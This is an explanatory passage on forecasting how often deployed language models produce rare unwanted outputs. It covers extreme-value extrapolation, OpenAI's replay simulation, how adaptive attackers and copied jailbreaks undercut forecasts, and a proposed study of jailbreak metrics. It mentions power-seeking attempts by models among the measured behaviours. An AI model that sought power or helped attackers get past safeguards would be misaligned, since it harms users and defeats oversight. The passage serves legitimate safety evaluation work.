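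Misuse reports cannot show how common each of these choices is, because they cover only the cases a company caught and chose to publish. Someone whose subtle jailbreak worked is probably less likely to appear in them than someone who triggered dozens of refusals.

### Forecasting from a small test

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues propose a way to extrapolate from a safety test, which may use a thousand queries, to the billions of queries a popular chatbot receives. For each query, they estimate an elicitation probability, p, the chance that the model responds with a particular unwanted behaviour. A query that gets a safe reply once might still have a p of one in 10,000.

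The queries with the highest p matter most, so the method uses extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of rare floods. It works roughly as follows:

1. Estimate p for each test query, by sampling many replies or by calculating the probability that the model gives to an unwanted one.
2. Convert each p into a score, z = −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier queries.
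3. Let S(z) be the share of queries with a score above z. Fit a straight line to the riskiest queries, log S(z) = a − bz.
4. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in n would exceed.

Setting S(z) to 1/n and solving for the highest probability gives

−log(p_max) = C × n^(−1/b),

where C = e^(−a/b). This is the same kind of curve that Hughes and colleagues fitted to their Best-of-N attacks, although here n counts different queries from many users and not variants of a single request.

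In the invented example below, the riskiest of 1,000 test queries has a p of about one in 22,000, so −log(p_max) is 10. The table shows the forecast if −log(p_max) halves with every tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast if it falls only to 60% of its previous value each time.

| Queries | Highest p if it halves | Highest p if it falls to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| 10,000 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
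| 100,000 | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000,000 | 29% | 12% |

A query in the test can thus almost never produce the behaviour, while another query after release produces it more than a quarter of the time. The table also shows how much the results depend on the slope of the fitted line, which the tester has to estimate from a few risky queries.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts against results from sets of queries up to a thousand times the size of the original sample. The behaviours included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and attempts by the model to gain power. They found that the highest elicitation probabilities grew predictably with the number of queries.

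OpenAI makes a different kind of forecast, based on real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labeled the replies with a program. It predicted, for example, that 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy before any separate filter is applied. OpenAI expected about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5.

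OpenAI checked the method by having GPT-5.5 rewrite its own past replies and comparing the resulting rates with the real ones. The median error was a factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might appear as 12 or about 8. That is a small error for rare events, but the test only shows that the simulation can reproduce past conversations. OpenAI could not fairly check the forecasts it had made before releasing GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the procedure.

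### Why attackers can defeat a forecast

Both methods assume that people will send similar queries before and after release. Most users probably will, since they have no reason to react to a new safeguard. But an attacker who is refused will change the next message, and may send a kind of query that the sample didn't include.

OpenAI's simulation leaves out how users would react to the new model because it replaces only the last reply in an old conversation. Suppose GPT-5.5 answered a harmful question and the user then asked for more detail. If GPT-5.6 Sol had refused the first question, the user might have rephrased it or left. The simulation still gives GPT-5.6 Sol the conversation that includes GPT-5.5's answer. OpenAI also uses only conversations from people who let it train on their data, so the sample may miss careful criminals who refuse permission.

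The problem gets worse when people copy a published jailbreak. Suppose a company expects 100 million queries and forecasts that one in a million will get a dangerous answer, or 100 in total. If 1,000 people then each use a published jailbreak ten times, and it works half the time, they add only 0.01% to the traffic but get 5,000 dangerous answers. Even if the forecast was exactly right for ordinary users, the actual total would be 5,100, or 51 times the forecast.

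Testers could reduce the first problem by extrapolating over attackers instead of queries. Each attacker would make a complete attempt, with time to adapt, and testers would estimate how the best result improves as the number of attackers grows from 50 to 500 to 5,000. They could try this method on contest records. They would still need a separate estimate of how fast a successful jailbreak spreads.

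### A study that would test the predictions

No published study appears to test directly whether a measure with a budget predicts later jailbreaks better than an average or worst-case success rate. The worst-case measure is at a disadvantage because it gives the same result for every system UK AISI has tested.

Researchers could study whether the measures agree and predict later events by running the same tests on each new model shortly before its release. They would record the attack success rate with one attempt, the same rate for an adaptive attacker at several larger budgets, the time to a first useful answer, and the expert hours needed for a universal jailbreak. The tests would have to use the final safeguards, because developers fix the weaknesses that earlier rounds reveal. An independent organisation would then store the results and predictions until the follow-up ended, perhaps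 after 90 days.

The study would also need to record how much effort attackers make after release. Suppose people find ten serious jailbreaks in one model during 10,000 hours of attacks, and two in another during 500 hours. The first has more incidents, but people broke the second four times as often per hour. A simple model of the expected number of incidents is

expected incidents = H × exp(α + βx),

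where H is the number of attacker hours, x is the result of the test before release, and the researchers estimate α and β from earlier releases. They would fit this model separately for each measure and see which one best predicted the incidents in later releases. Providers could estimate H from their logs, much as Anthropic estimated hours in its bounties.

Strong safeguards may discourage people from trying to jailbreak a model, and dividing incidents by attacker hours could hide this benefit. The researchers should therefore also predict the total number of incidents, which requires forecasting attacker hours (H) before release.

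The study would also need an agreed definition of an incident. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks could be a starting point. If Anthropic's account is right, the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension would probably get the lowest rating. The scale also scores how easy a jailbreak is to find, so expert hours would partly predict severity by definition. The study should therefore leave out that part of the score. Independent reviewers should rate each incident without knowing the earlier test results.

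Counting incidents fairly may be harder than rating them, because a simple count of public reports could make a company that is more open to reports look less secure. Anthropic accepts reports of cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 from anyone, without requiring a confidentiality agreement. Rich Barton-Cooper, a co-author of the AI Frontiers article, says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI a report of a universal jailbreak and received only an automated reply.

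Two independent lists would help to estimate how many incidents are missing. If a provider's logs reveal 20 jailbreaks, outside researchers report 15, and six are on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 6 = 50.

The two lists together contain 29 different jailbreaks, so if the total is about 50, about 21 would be on neither list. The estimate assumes that being on one list does not make a jailbreak more likely to be on the other. Widely shared jailbreaks are probably more likely to appear on both, which would make the true total higher than 50.

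The study could start to give answers with fairly few releases. Suppose a measure divides models into a strong group that averages one serious incident in 90 days and a weak group that averages three. If incidents occur independently, about eight models per group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the variance of the counts is twice what independence implies, which seems likely when people copy each other, the study would need about 16 per group. Showing that one measure predicts better than another would take more models, because measures that agree about most models make almost the same predictions.
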